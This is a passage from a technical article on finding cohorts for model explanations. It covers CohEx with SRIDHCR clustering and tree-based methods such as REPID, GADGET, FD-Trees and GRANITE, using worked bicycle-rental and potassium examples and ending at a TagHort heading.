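Any supervised clustering algorithm can do step 5. Meng and colleagues use SRIDHCR.

The published pseudocode averages the explanations before it changes the cohorts, so the explanations it returns belong to the previous cohorts unless the last reclustering changed nothing. Recomputing the explanations for the final cohorts corrects this.

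### A worked example

Suppose that a model predicts how many bicycles a rental station will lend in an hour. On working days it predicts 30 in the rush hour and 10 at other times, whatever the weather. On days off it predicts 30 if the weather is dry and 10 if it is wet, whatever the time. The data set contains one hour of each kind:

| Row | Day | Time | Weather | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
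| 1 | Working | Rush | Dry | 30 |
| 2 | Working | Rush | Wet | 30 |
| 3 | Working | Quiet | Dry | 10 |
| 4 | Working | Quiet | Wet | 10 |
| 5 | Off | Rush | Dry | 30 |
| 6 | Off | Rush | Wet | 10 |
| 7 | Off | Quiet | Dry | 30 |
| 8 | Off | Quiet | Wet | 10 |

We use SHAP with absolute values as the explainer, since signed scores would average to zero in every cohort. We expect two cohorts and set λ to 10. We code the features so that a different type of day counts as 4 units of distance, a different time as 2 and different weather as 1.

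Suppose CohEx randomly picks rows 1 and 3 as the starting representatives. They differ only in the time, so every row joins the representative with the same time. The cohorts are then the rush hours (rows 1, 2, 5 and 6) and the quiet hours (rows 3, 4, 7 and 8).

**Recomputation.** The average prediction for the rush-hour cohort is 25. Consider row 2, a wet working day. If SHAP knows only the type of day, the average is 30. If it knows only the weather, the average is 20, because half the reference rows are working days (30) and half are days off (10). With both known, the prediction is 30. The type of day therefore adds 5 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it scores 7.5. The weather adds −5 or 0, so it scores −2.5, or 2.5 in absolute value. The time scores 0 because all the reference rows have the same time. The other rows work the same way:

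| Row | Day | Time | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

**Averaging** gives both cohorts the same explanation: 5 for the day, 0 for the time and 5 for the weather. The loss is 12.5. The explanation is poor because it gives the time no importance and does not show that the weather matters only on days off.

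**Reclustering.** SRIDHCR now keeps the scores in the table fixed. Suppose it starts from rows 1 and 3. It has eight possible moves, six additions and two removals. Adding any day off is best. If it adds row 5, all the days off join that row, and the loss falls to 6.25. The penalty for a third cohort is 10 × √(1/8) = 3.54, so the total is 9.79, still below 12.5. Removing row 3 then merges the working days into one cohort. The loss stays at 6.25 and the penalty disappears. No further move helps, so the new cohorts are the working days and the days off.

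In the second round, with only working days as reference data, the time scores 10 for every row and the other features score 0. On days off, the weather scores 10 and the others 0. The members of each cohort now have identical explanations, so the loss is 0. Further rounds cannot improve on this, and CohEx stops.

The loss reaches exactly zero because each feature has two equally common values, so every row is equally far from the average. With a continuous feature, the scores would vary even within the correct cohorts.

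### Why neither step can come first

A simpler method would compute the explanations once and then cluster. In the bicycle example, SHAP scores computed against all eight rows lead to the correct cohorts. But the explanation for working days would be 2.5 for the day, 7.5 for the time and 2.5 for the weather, although the model ignores the weather on working days. Recomputing the scores afterwards would correct this, but the original scores may produce the wrong cohorts, as with LIME in Meng and colleagues' simulated medical example.

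The opposite order would fix the cohorts first and then explain them. The eight rows contain every combination of the three features, so the features alone give no reason to divide by type of day rather than by time or weather. Type of day is the better division because the model behaves differently on working days and days off, and we can see this only from its predictions or explanations.

### What CohEx does not guarantee

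Meng and colleagues state that the loop need not converge. K-means also alternates between two steps, assigning points to centres and moving the centres, but both steps reduce the same loss, so it cannot cycle indefinitely. In CohEx, reclustering reduces the loss for the old explanations, and recomputation then replaces them. In the bicycle example, SRIDHCR scored the correct cohorts at 6.25, and recomputation lowered their loss to 0. Recomputation can also raise the loss, so a change that looked like an improvement may turn out to be a mistake. The stopping rule ensures that the algorithm ends, but the cohorts may still be changing when it does.

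CohEx also does not guarantee the best solution. SRIDHCR can stop at a solution that it cannot improve by adding or removing a single representative, even if a very different solution would be better. In the bicycle example, this happens if λ is above 17.7. The penalty for a third cohort then outweighs the improvement it brings, so the search stays at the division by time, although the correct answer needs only two cohorts. Replacing row 3 with row 5 would give the correct cohorts in one step, but SRIDHCR cannot exchange representatives and has to rely on a new random start. Of the 28 possible pairs of starting representatives, 16 lead directly to the correct cohorts.

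Zeidat and colleagues studied these traps by running SRIDHCR 1,000 times from each of several starting sizes on a data set of 846 vehicle silhouettes. Depending on the settings, between 50% and 75% of the runs gave distinct solutions. The final number of clusters also depended strongly on the initial number:

| Initial representatives | Clusters in the best solution | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.260 |
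| 75 | 117 | 0.232 |
| 300 | 203 | 0.241 |

With class labels, the search often has no direction to follow, because impurity is a count and many solutions have exactly the same score. When Eick and colleagues drew pairs of random solutions with ten representatives for the Iris data, 5.8% of the pairs tied on the supervised score, but only 0.0004% tied on the average distance to the representative, which is continuous. CohEx uses explanations instead of labels, and its loss is also continuous for most explainers, so ties should be rare, but the loss can still have many local minima.

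Eick and colleagues also tested an evolutionary search called SCEC, which found the best solutions in almost all their experiments. It maintains a population of 400 solutions for 1,500 generations. In each generation, it replaces individual representatives at random and combines pairs of solutions. When it combines two solutions, it keeps every representative they share and each of the others with a probability of 50%. On the vehicle data, with β at 0.4, SCEC scored 0.247 and SRIDHCR 0.265. SRIDHCR still scored worse when given as much time as SCEC.

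However, those SRIDHCR runs all started with few representatives. Starting from 75 representatives with the same β, SRIDHCR reached 0.232, which is better than SCEC's score. Trying several starting sizes may therefore help as much as changing the algorithm. For CohEx, which usually needs only a few cohorts, a user could start some searches with two or three times *k*\* representatives and let SRIDHCR remove the surplus.

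### When the best score belongs to the wrong cohorts

Even a perfect search would find the wrong cohorts if the objective favoured them. With SHAP, it does so in the potassium example, where the correct split by BMI doubles the loss, whether the scores are signed or absolute. The penalty is never higher for one cohort than for two, so no choice of λ or *k*\* makes the BMI split score better than a single cohort. With LIME's slopes, the objective does favour the BMI split, provided that recomputation leaves the slopes close to their original values.

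The cause is that CohEx counts the variation of SHAP scores within a correct cohort as loss. In the appendix to *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues interpret CohEx's objective as a measure of feature interactions, because it compares SHAP scores with their regional average. But that average is a single number, and their interpretation would require a curve with a separate value for each level of the feature. In the high-BMI group, the model depends only on potassium and has no interactions, yet the loss is 650 with signed scores.

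LIME can fail for the opposite reason. If its kernel is very wide, it fits almost the same line for every member of a cohort, so the loss is close to zero however the user divides the data. Before running CohEx, it is therefore worth testing the explainer on a simple artificial model whose correct cohorts are known, to check that those cohorts have the lowest loss.

### Cost

Meng and colleagues give the running time as O(*nmkT*), where *n* is the number of random starts, *m* the average number of rounds per start, *k* the average number of cohorts and *T* the average time to explain one cohort. With 20 starts, 10 rounds and 4 cohorts, the procedure has to explain 800 cohorts, which takes more than 13 hours at one minute per cohort. An explainer that produces unstable explanations can also increase *m* by prolonging the loop. For explainers that rely on sampling, such as the general-purpose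 version of SHAP, Meng and colleagues suggest adjusting settings like the sample size.

This formula leaves out the time for reclustering. Each step of SRIDHCR scores as many alternatives as there are instances, so a data set of 2,582 people requires 2,582 trial clusterings per step. On the 846 vehicles, an average run took 33 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer in 2005. SRIDHCR's random restarts multiply this time, and CohEx runs SRIDHCR once per round. SCEC would be much slower. On the Iris data, it took 1,019 seconds, while 50 runs of SRIDHCR took 13 seconds.

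Storing predictions can save time. GRANITE, for instance, first calculates the model's predictions for all the mixed rows it needs, then averages the relevant ones for each region. This took less than 10 seconds for 1,000 instances with 30 features. The same approach works for exact SHAP if there are few features. For the bicycle data, 512 stored predictions (8 × 8 pairs of rows for each of 8 subsets of features) would be enough for every possible cohort. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, so CohEx needs an approximation.

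### Explainers without reference data

Recomputation has no effect on saliency maps and other gradient methods, so Meng and colleagues recommend computing all the explanations once and then running the supervised clustering once. This takes much less computation and avoids the convergence problem because the explanations stay fixed.

### Choices for the user

**Feature scaling.** The units of the features determine which instances are close together. In the bicycle example, the type of day had the largest weight. If it counted as 1 unit and the weather as 4, only 4 of the 28 pairs of representatives would give the correct cohorts, instead of 16. Eick and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. This prevents a feature from dominating the distances because of its units, but a single extreme value can squeeze the feature's other values into a small part of the range.

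CohEx measures straight-line (Euclidean) distance, while Eick and colleagues add up the absolute differences (Manhattan distance). Meng and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance suits small, centred images of digits but may fail for more complicated images, where two pictures of the same thing can have very different pixels. The warning covers explanations as well as inputs, since CohEx measures distance in both. For tables with many columns, a user could measure input distance using only the features that matter for describing the cohorts. Meng and colleagues similarly select certain features as descriptors in their work on TagHort.

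**Categorical features.** One-hot encoding is a common way to handle categorical features. It gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. The inflammation study used it for discrete characteristics such as ethnicity and education. Two people in different categories differ in two columns, which adds 2 to their squared distance, while an age scaled from 0 to 1 adds at most 1. Dividing the one-hot columns by √2 makes both maximums 1. Zeidat and colleagues point out that real rows represent clusters of such data better than averages do, because the average of several categories is not a category.

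The objective does not set a minimum cohort size, and with SHAP it can reward tiny cohorts because their scores are all close to zero. In the potassium example with signed scores and *k*\* = 2, eight cohorts of one patient each have a better objective value than the BMI split unless λ is above 750, even though they explain nothing. GRANITE requires at least 20 instances per region by default. The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, reports a recommendation of 200 to 1,000 reference rows for tree-based SHAP. With a minimum of 200, the 2,582 people in the inflammation study could form at most 12 cohorts. A user can enforce the minimum by rejecting any move in SRIDHCR that would create a smaller cohort.

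## Forming cohorts with decision trees

CohEx draws cohort boundaries between representatives, whereas a decision tree splits the input space one feature at a time. Each of the tree's cohorts therefore has a short list of conditions, such as "BMI above 27.5 and at most 3 g of potassium". These cohorts are box-shaped regions, so when SHAP mixes feature values from rows in the same cohort, the resulting row also falls in that cohort.

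### Recursive splitting

Tree methods for cohorts adapt CART, a classic algorithm for growing decision trees:

1. Start with all instances in one region.
2. Try dividing the region at various thresholds on each feature.
3. For each trial split, compute a loss in both halves and add the two.
4. Keep the split with the lowest total.
5. Repeat within each half until the tree reaches a depth limit, the regions become too small or the loss stops improving.
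6. In some methods, prune the tree by undoing splits that reduced the loss too little to justify an extra region.

The methods differ mainly in the loss. *REPID* (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) handles one feature at a time. It centres each instance's ICE curve for that feature by subtracting the curve's average, so that only the shape matters. The loss is the squared distance between these centred curves and their average in the region, summed over the instances and a grid of feature values.

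For the eight patients, take potassium as the feature of interest and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 g as the grid. Each centred curve rises or falls by 20 points per gram and crosses zero at 3 g. The average curve is flat, so each patient adds 1,600 + 400 + 0 + 400 + 1,600 = 4,000 to the loss, for a total of 32,000. REPID does not split on the feature of interest, which leaves seven possible splits on BMI:

| Split between BMIs of | Loss |
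|---|---|
| 18 and 19 | 27,429 |
| 19 and 21 | 21,333 |
| 21 and 22 | 12,800 |
| 22 and 33 | 0 |
| 33 and 34 | 12,800 |
| 34 and 36 | 21,333 |
| 36 and 37 | 27,429 |

The correct split removes the whole loss.

### Why the loss targets interactions

We can write any model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus a term for each interaction between two or more features:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

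In the potassium model, the constant is 50% and both main effects are zero. All the variation comes from the interaction, which adds 20 points per gram above 3 g for high-BMI patients and subtracts 20 for the others. A partial dependence plot shows only the main effect when the features are independent, so it is flat. Among high-BMI patients, the interaction term depends only on potassium, so splitting on BMI turns it into a main effect that an average curve can show.

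The REPID paper proves that its loss contains only interactions involving the feature of interest. A loss of zero therefore means that the average curve has the right shape for every instance in the region.

In the paper's simulated example, the slope of a feature *x*<sub>2</sub> depends on two other features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. When *x*<sub>3</sub> is 0, the slope is 16 if *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and 8 otherwise; when *x*<sub>3</sub> is 1, it is 0 if *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and −8 otherwise. Applied to a random forest trained on 500 such observations, REPID split first on *x*<sub>3</sub>, which removed 83.5% of the loss, and then on *x*<sub>1</sub> in both halves, removing another 14%. The exact shares for the true function are 80% and 20%, so the tree found the right features in the right order.

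REPID's regions are less uniform on real data. For a model of survival on the Titanic, it divided the effect of age mainly by sex, passenger class and fare. Predicted survival fell steeply from birth to an age of 20 or 30 among men in the middle and lower classes, but was high at every age among women who travelled in the higher classes or paid high fares. These regions removed 64% of the loss, so their average curves still leave out a good deal of variation.

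### One tree for several features

REPID needs a separate tree for each feature of interest, and the trees usually give different regions. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), a 2023 method by Herbinger and colleagues, grows one tree for several features by summing their losses. The user chooses which features to explain and which ones the tree may split on. REPID is the special case of GADGET with one feature to explain.

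GADGET also works with accumulated local effects (ALE) plots and SHAP scores. ALE plots change a feature only slightly for each instance and add up the resulting changes in the prediction, which avoids many unrealistic rows. For SHAP, GADGET measures how far the scores lie from a curve fitted to them. With all eight patients as reference data, the potassium scores lie on two crossing lines, so the fitted curve is flat and the loss (the average squared distance from the curve) is 162.5. After the BMI split, each group's recomputed scores lie on one line, so the loss is 0.

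GADGET therefore favours the correct split where CohEx does not. This advantage comes from its loss, which a clustering algorithm could minimise too.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET's loss eventually reaches zero if the tree can split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest. The theorem does not limit how many regions this takes.

### FD-Trees

Laberge and colleagues object that GADGET is slow with SHAP because it recomputes the scores after every split and fits a new curve for every candidate split. It also needs a second tree for partial dependence. Their method, FD-Trees (functional decomposition trees), computes a table of predictions for mixed rows once and grows a single tree that serves several explainers.

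An FD-Tree minimises what they call the lack of additivity, meaning the part of the model that is not a sum of one-feature functions. They define a family of losses that measure it. One is the cost of exclusion, the average squared error from replacing the model with its constant and main effects. The others measure disagreement between a feature's score when it is the only one known ("alone"), its SHAP score, and its score when all the others are already known ("added last"). If the features are independent, each loss is a weighted sum of the variances of the interactions:

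| Loss | Weight of a two-feature interaction | Weight of a three-feature interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of exclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Alone against added last | 2 | 3 |
| Alone against SHAP | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SHAP against added last | 1/2 | 4/3 |

The potassium interaction has a variance of 650, so the four losses are 650, 1,300, 325 and 325. All of them fall to 0 after the BMI split.

Laberge and colleagues grew 540 trees to explain random forests and boosted trees on six data sets. Even random splits reduced the disagreement between explainers, because narrower reference data make all the scores smaller. They therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary CART trees fitted to the model's predictions. The CART trees shrank the scores the most, but FD-Trees reduced the disagreement more, so smaller scores alone do not explain the improvement. The choice among GADGET's partial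 dependence loss, the cost of exclusion and "alone against added last" often made no significant difference. It did in 7 of 12 comparisons, and "alone against added last" was best in those.

On the census income data, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married people from unmarried ones. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people and raised it for unmarried ones.

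FD-Trees can produce misleading jumps in explanations. If a tree splits on the hour at 6 a.m., the explanation for the hour can jump there even if the model's predictions change smoothly, because the two regions use different reference data.

Greedy splitting can also miss a pattern that needs two splits. Suppose potassium raises the risk for older people with a high BMI and younger people with a low BMI, and lowers it by the same amount for the other two groups. If the four groups are the same size, splitting by age or BMI alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in each half, so the loss does not change. A method that stops when a split brings no improvement will never find the four groups. Laberge and colleagues suggest searching several splits ahead, which takes more computation.

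### Splitting to remove dependence between features

Like interactions, correlated features can also make explanations misleading, because replacing the values of one at random creates unrealistic rows. Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, use trees to find regions where a feature is nearly independent of the others. Each tree predicts that feature from the others. A CART tree detects differences only in the feature's average value, so they also test transformation trees, which compare whole distributions.

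Within a suitable region, swapping a feature's values between instances produces realistic rows. In a bicycle rental example, Molnar and colleagues found that temperature helped predict rentals in winter but not in summer.

These trees use only the data, not the target model. In the potassium example, both BMI groups have the same four potassium values, so separating them would not help a tree predict potassium. The approach also works less well when features depend on each other smoothly. With two normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9, the splits made unrealistic rows much rarer, but the features were still correlated within each region.

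### GRANITE's three operators

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their daily work. GRANITE traces this disagreement to two causes, interactions and dependence, and treats both in one framework. Herbinger and colleagues describe an explanation method as a sequence of three operations.

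**Masking** determines what replaces the unknown features. Baseline masking uses a single fixed row. As in the two versions of SHAP, conditional masking takes the known features into account and marginal masking does not.

**Behaviour** is the quantity to explain. It can be the prediction for one instance (local), the variance of the predictions (sensitivity) or the model's accuracy (risk).

**Interaction** determines how much of a joint effect each feature receives. A pure effect is the feature's score by itself, without interactions. A partial effect is its Shapley value, which includes a share of each interaction. A full effect is its score when added last, which includes all of each interaction.

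Familiar methods are combinations of these choices. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the instances and measures the loss of accuracy.

| Method | Masking | Behaviour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | Marginal | Local | Pure |
| SHAP, usual version | Marginal | Local | Partial |
| Centred ICE curves | Marginal | Local | Full |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Risk | Full |
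| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional | Risk | Full |

GRANITE compares two methods that explain the same behaviour but differ in how they mask features or handle interactions, and looks for regions that minimise their disagreement. Like CohEx, it takes each region's reference data only from that region.

### What the theorems mean

Theorem 1 concerns two methods with the same masking. For a feature *i*, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of the interactions that include *i*:

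$$\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i)=\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\ge 2}\bigl(w_1^S-w_2^S\bigr)\,\Delta(S)$$

Here Δ(*S*) is what the features in *S* contribute jointly, beyond the contributions of all smaller subsets. The weight is 0 for a pure effect, 1/|*S*| for a partial effect and 1 for a full effect. For patient E, potassium and BMI jointly contribute 30 points, so potassium's pure, partial and full scores are 0, 15 and 30.

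If a region contains no interactions, the methods must agree there. They can also agree on a single instance that has interactions, because a feature's interactions of +5 and −5 would cancel. By Theorem 2, this cancellation cannot happen on average when the features are independent, because the average squared disagreement between full and pure local effects is then a sum of interaction variances, none of which can be negative.

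Theorem 3 concerns two local methods that differ only in masking, one conditional and the other marginal. Their disagreement is itself an explanation, obtained by applying the same interaction operator to

$$\delta(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w-1)\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The expectation uses marginal masking. The ratio *w* compares how likely the filled-in values are given the known features with how likely they are in general. If the features are independent within a region, *w* is always 1 and the disagreement disappears. The simpler marginal explanations then no longer depend on unrealistic combinations of values.

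### A toy model with both kinds of disagreement

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the theorems with the model on which they compare marginal and conditional masking:

$$f(x)=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$$

Feature 1 is normally distributed around 0. Features 2 and 3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and feature 4 is normally distributed around the value of feature 3.

Consider an instance with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2, *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1, *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>4</sub> = 2. With all the data as reference, the pure effect of feature 1 is 0, because the positive and negative values of *x*<sub>2</sub> cancel. Its full effect is 3 × 2 × (−1) = −6. The pure effect of feature 4 is 4 under marginal masking. Under conditional masking it is 4.96, because a high *x*<sub>4</sub> also suggests that *x*<sub>3</sub> is 1. Restricting the data to a region changes the scores as follows:

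| Score | All data | x₂ = −1 | x₃ = 1 | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, pure | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Feature 1, full | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Feature 4, pure, marginal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 4, pure, conditional | 4.96 | 4.96 | 2 | 2 |

Splitting on *x*<sub>2</sub> removes the disagreement about feature 1, and splitting on *x*<sub>3</sub> removes the one about feature 4. The scores for feature 4 fall to 2 because they are now relative to the average of *x*<sub>4</sub> in that region, which is 1, instead of the overall average of 0. GRANITE would find the split on *x*<sub>2</sub> when comparing pure and full effects, and the split on *x*<sub>3</sub> when comparing marginal and conditional masking. Herbinger and colleagues minimise the two kinds of disagreement separately, but note that a user could minimise both at once.

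### The search and its cost

GRANITE stores predictions for rows that combine one feature from one instance with all the other features from another. With *N* instances and *d* features, this takes *dN*² predictions, or 10 million for 1,000 instances and 10 features.

By default, the search considers about 40 thresholds per feature. It grows the tree before pruning it, so it can find a pattern that needs two splits if it happens to make the right first split. Pruning uses a penalty α for each region, 0.05 by default. As with λ in CohEx, a suitable α depends on the scale of the explanations.

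GRANITE's published objective adds up the regions' average disagreements without weighting them by size, so a region of 20 instances counts as much as one of 900. REPID and GADGET avoid this by summing over instances. Weighting each region's average by its number of instances would fix the problem in GRANITE.

The search takes time proportional to

$$2^{\text{depth}}\,d^2N^2B$$

where *B* is the number of thresholds per feature. Doubling the number of instances or features therefore roughly quadruples the time. Memory is often the tighter limit. The stored predictions take about 80 megabytes for 1,000 instances and 10 features, but about 16 gigabytes for 14,000 instances. Herbinger and colleagues therefore use samples of 1,000 to 2,000 instances to find the regions.

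### Results on bicycle rentals

The main test used hourly bicycle rentals, with ten features describing the time and weather. To explain a gradient boosting model, GRANITE minimised the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence plots. It found three regions, based on the hour and whether the day was a working one. Predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. In the early morning on working days, all the curves were flat.

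Herbinger and colleagues also measured how much disagreement remained at different depths. They learned the regions on training data, measured the disagreement on test data and averaged the results over five runs. A tree of depth 1 has at most two regions, and trees of depth 2 and 3 have at most four and eight. The figures are percentages of the disagreement without any splits:

| Explanations compared | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
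|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | Gradient boosting | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| ICE curves and partial dependence | Neural network | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| ICE curves and partial dependence | Random forest | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Full and pure risk | Gradient boosting | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Conditional and marginal curves | Gradient boosting | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | Gradient boosting | 26 | 6 | 3 |

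The first split accounts for most of the fall in disagreement for every model, which suggests that the working-day pattern is a real feature of the predictions. However, the table has no random tree for comparison. Even random splits reduce disagreement by shrinking the scores, so some of the fall to 4% may have the same cause.

In the last row, permutation importance ranked the working-day feature second, while the conditional version gave it no importance because the day of the week and the holiday calendar together determine it. After GRANITE split the data, both versions gave it no importance within the regions. The model still depends on the feature, but its role now appears in the cohort's description, as BMI's does in the potassium example.

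### Effects that vary smoothly

GRANITE works best when the model changes abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may require many regions. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The effect of one then changes gradually with the other, so no finite number of splits removes the interaction completely. Two equal regions leave 25% of the average squared disagreement between pure and full effects, and four leave 6%. But if the model is a sum of three such products, each of different features, reaching 25% takes eight regions, because each product needs its own split.

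One solution is to leave interactions between two features in place and remove only those among three or more, as GRANITE can do. In one simulation, a model contained different two-feature products depending on the sign of a third feature. A single split on that feature removed the three-way interactions, and the user could then read each product from a two-dimensional plot. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, reduce disagreement by grouping features. Each group receives a single score, so interactions within it no longer cause explainers to disagree.

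### Trees or clusters

Herbinger and colleagues call VINE and CohEx heuristic and argue that clustering often produces regions that people cannot interpret. The REPID paper supports this criticism with a simulation. VINE found sensible groups when set to two clusters, but when set to five, it merged the five into three, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes. A tree avoids VINE's separate labelling step because its splits already describe the regions.

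It is fair to call CohEx's loss "heuristic", because it has no guarantee comparable to GRANITE's theorems about what its loss measures, and it can prefer the wrong cohorts when used with SHAP. The word is less fair as a contrast between the searches, since GRANITE's search is also greedy and need not find the best regions. GRANITE's definition of a region also allows other shapes, including groups based on proximity, and Laberge and colleagues suggest k-means regions for future work.

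Clustering has a clear advantage over trees when the model's boundary is slanted. Suppose the effect of *x*<sub>3</sub> changes sign when *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> crosses zero, and all three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The best single split leaves 75% of REPID's loss for *x*<sub>3</sub>, and a greedy tree with four regions still leaves about 40%. Clustering can reproduce the boundary exactly with two representatives, one on each side of it.

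The gap is larger when many features contribute to the boundary. Suppose a model follows one rule for patients with at least five of nine risk factors and another rule for everyone else. A tree needs 252 regions to separate the two groups exactly, because it checks one factor at a time until it has found five present or five absent, and each possible sequence of results ends in its own region. CohEx needs only two representatives, one patient with all nine factors and one with none, provided the two are otherwise alike. Clustering also did better in the earlier tests of R-LOCO, where the clustered version was more accurate than the tree version on all three artificial models.

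Slanted regions also have a drawback, because SHAP's mixed rows can cross their boundaries. A small change in the data can produce different splits in a tree, a weakness the REPID paper acknowledges. A tree is therefore a good starting point for a user who expects a few sharp rules, and clustering is worth trying for one who expects many features to act together. *Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by clustering feature importances to build shallow trees.

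## Choosing the number of cohorts and describing them

Trees and clustering methods both need a limit on the number of cohorts. The generalizability loss cannot determine this limit, because the loss is zero when every instance has its own cohort. Before that point, recomputation can make the loss rise when a cohort is split, as it does with SHAP after the BMI split. Meng and colleagues compared four methods on simulated patients at different numbers of cohorts. More cohorts gave a lower loss, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The loss can therefore help a user choose a method, but not the number of cohorts.

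### Ways to choose the number

The simplest way is for the user to decide how many cohorts a reader can absorb, as with CohEx's expected number *k*\*. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) is open about making such a choice. The researchers clustered the SHAP vectors of 20,000 census tracts and computed the silhouette score, a common measure of how well clusters are separated. If *a* is an instance's average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

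$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The researchers chose three clusters, although the average score was higher for two (0.40 versus 0.35). Two clusters only separated rural tracts from the rest, while three also divided the non-rural tracts by poverty and education. The researchers call this choice pragmatic and exploratory.

Cohorts can have a high silhouette score and still be wrong. If SHAP uses all eight patients in the potassium example as reference data, patients with the same predicted risk have identical SHAP scores. Four clusters then have a perfect average silhouette of 1, compared with 0.87 for two, but each of the four clusters puts a low-BMI patient with a high-BMI one. The silhouette score also needs at least two clusters, so comparing scores cannot determine whether to split the data at all. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which clusters the explanations of many refitted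 models, solves this by setting a minimum score and using a single cluster if no number of clusters reaches it.

Sometimes a finer division is real but hardly matters. When Lin and Fukuyama clustered their simulated data more finely, one cluster split into two with almost the same explanations. The two differed mainly in a feature designed to have little influence. Whether to report the split depends on the reader's purpose.

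**A pruning penalty**, such as GRANITE's α, is a fixed amount added for each cohort, so a single split survives only if it lowers the total disagreement by at least α. Herbinger and colleagues also do not split a region whose disagreement is already below α. The result depends on the units in which risk is measured. Suppose potassium changed the risk by 10 points per gram instead of 20. With risks in percentage points, the disagreement between the "alone" and "added last" scores would be 325, and GRANITE with its default α of 0.05 would make the BMI split, given enough patients. With risks written as fractions, the same disagreement would be 0.0325, and GRANITE would report a single cohort.

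**Stability** across repeated runs shows whether a grouping is an accident of one fit. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a local model for each of 157 cars to explain their predicted fuel economy, then repeats the fits after slightly perturbing the outcomes. It combines the runs by evidence accumulation, which counts how often each pair of cars falls in the same cluster, so a group that appears in only one fit has little influence. The three final groups have different predictive features, such as the number of cylinders among the least efficient cars and engine displacement among the most efficient. However, the paper used the silhouette score to choose three groups. Stability is better for rejecting a number of cohorts than for choosing one, because a single cohort is always perfectly stable.

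**Held-out error** measures how well the cohorts predict the explanations of instances that did not help to form them. Suppose that each LIME slope in the potassium example is the true value of ±20 plus random noise with a variance of 3, which is about what the eight slopes show. If a cohort has *m* members, all from the same BMI group, the noise in its average has a variance of 3/*m*. The expected squared error for a new patient is then 3(1 + 1/*m*), while the expected loss on the members themselves is 3(1 − 1/*m*). Averaged over many such samples, the results are:

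| Cohorts | Members in each | Loss on members | Error on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 403 | 403 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The loss keeps falling, but the error on new patients is lowest with two cohorts, which is the correct number. This makes choosing by held-out error the best of these rules when the explanations are fixed. If several numbers of cohorts have almost the same error, the smallest is preferable.

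Recomputing the SHAP scores weakens the test, because the scores shrink as the reference data become more alike. The error on new instances can therefore keep falling just because the cohorts are narrower. In GRANITE's bicycle experiments, the disagreement on test data was still falling at depth 3, the greatest tree depth compared. A user can allow for this by counting only the improvement over the same number of random cohorts of the same sizes, much as Laberge and colleagues compared their trees with random ones.

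### Why a representative is a poor label

CohEx defines each cohort by a representative, but showing readers the representative explains little. Suppose the representatives are patient A (BMI 34, 4 g of potassium) and patient C (BMI 21, 4.5 g). The boundary between their cohorts is at a BMI of about 27.5, and potassium hardly affects who belongs to which. But a reader who sees only the representatives might think that the first cohort consists of people who consume about 4 g of potassium.

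Membership depends on all the representatives together. An instance *x* belongs to the cohort of *c<sub>j</sub>* if, for every other representative *c<sub>l</sub>*,

$$2\,(c_l-c_j)\cdot x\;\le\;\lVert c_l\rVert^2-\lVert c_j\rVert^2$$

With four cohorts and 37 features, that means three inequalities with up to 37 coefficients each.

In a small user study of Cluster-Explorer by Ofek and Somech, twelve people with a background in computer science rated descriptions of clusters from 1 to 7, using data sets with 13, 33 and 128 attributes. Showing the data point closest to the cluster's average scored 1.72, and Cluster-Explorer's rules scored 5.97. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the rules, because participants also saw how accurate each rule was. Participants gave only their opinions of the descriptions, and were not tested on whether they could use them to assign new instances to clusters.

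For their bicycle cohorts, Meng and colleagues also list the two categorical features on which members agree most and the two continuous features on which they differ most from the overall average. This list is easier to read, but it describes typical members and leaves the cohort's boundary unclear. Members may agree on a feature only because nearly everything in the data set has the same value. The CohEx paper suggests tags or rules as a future improvement.

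### TagHort

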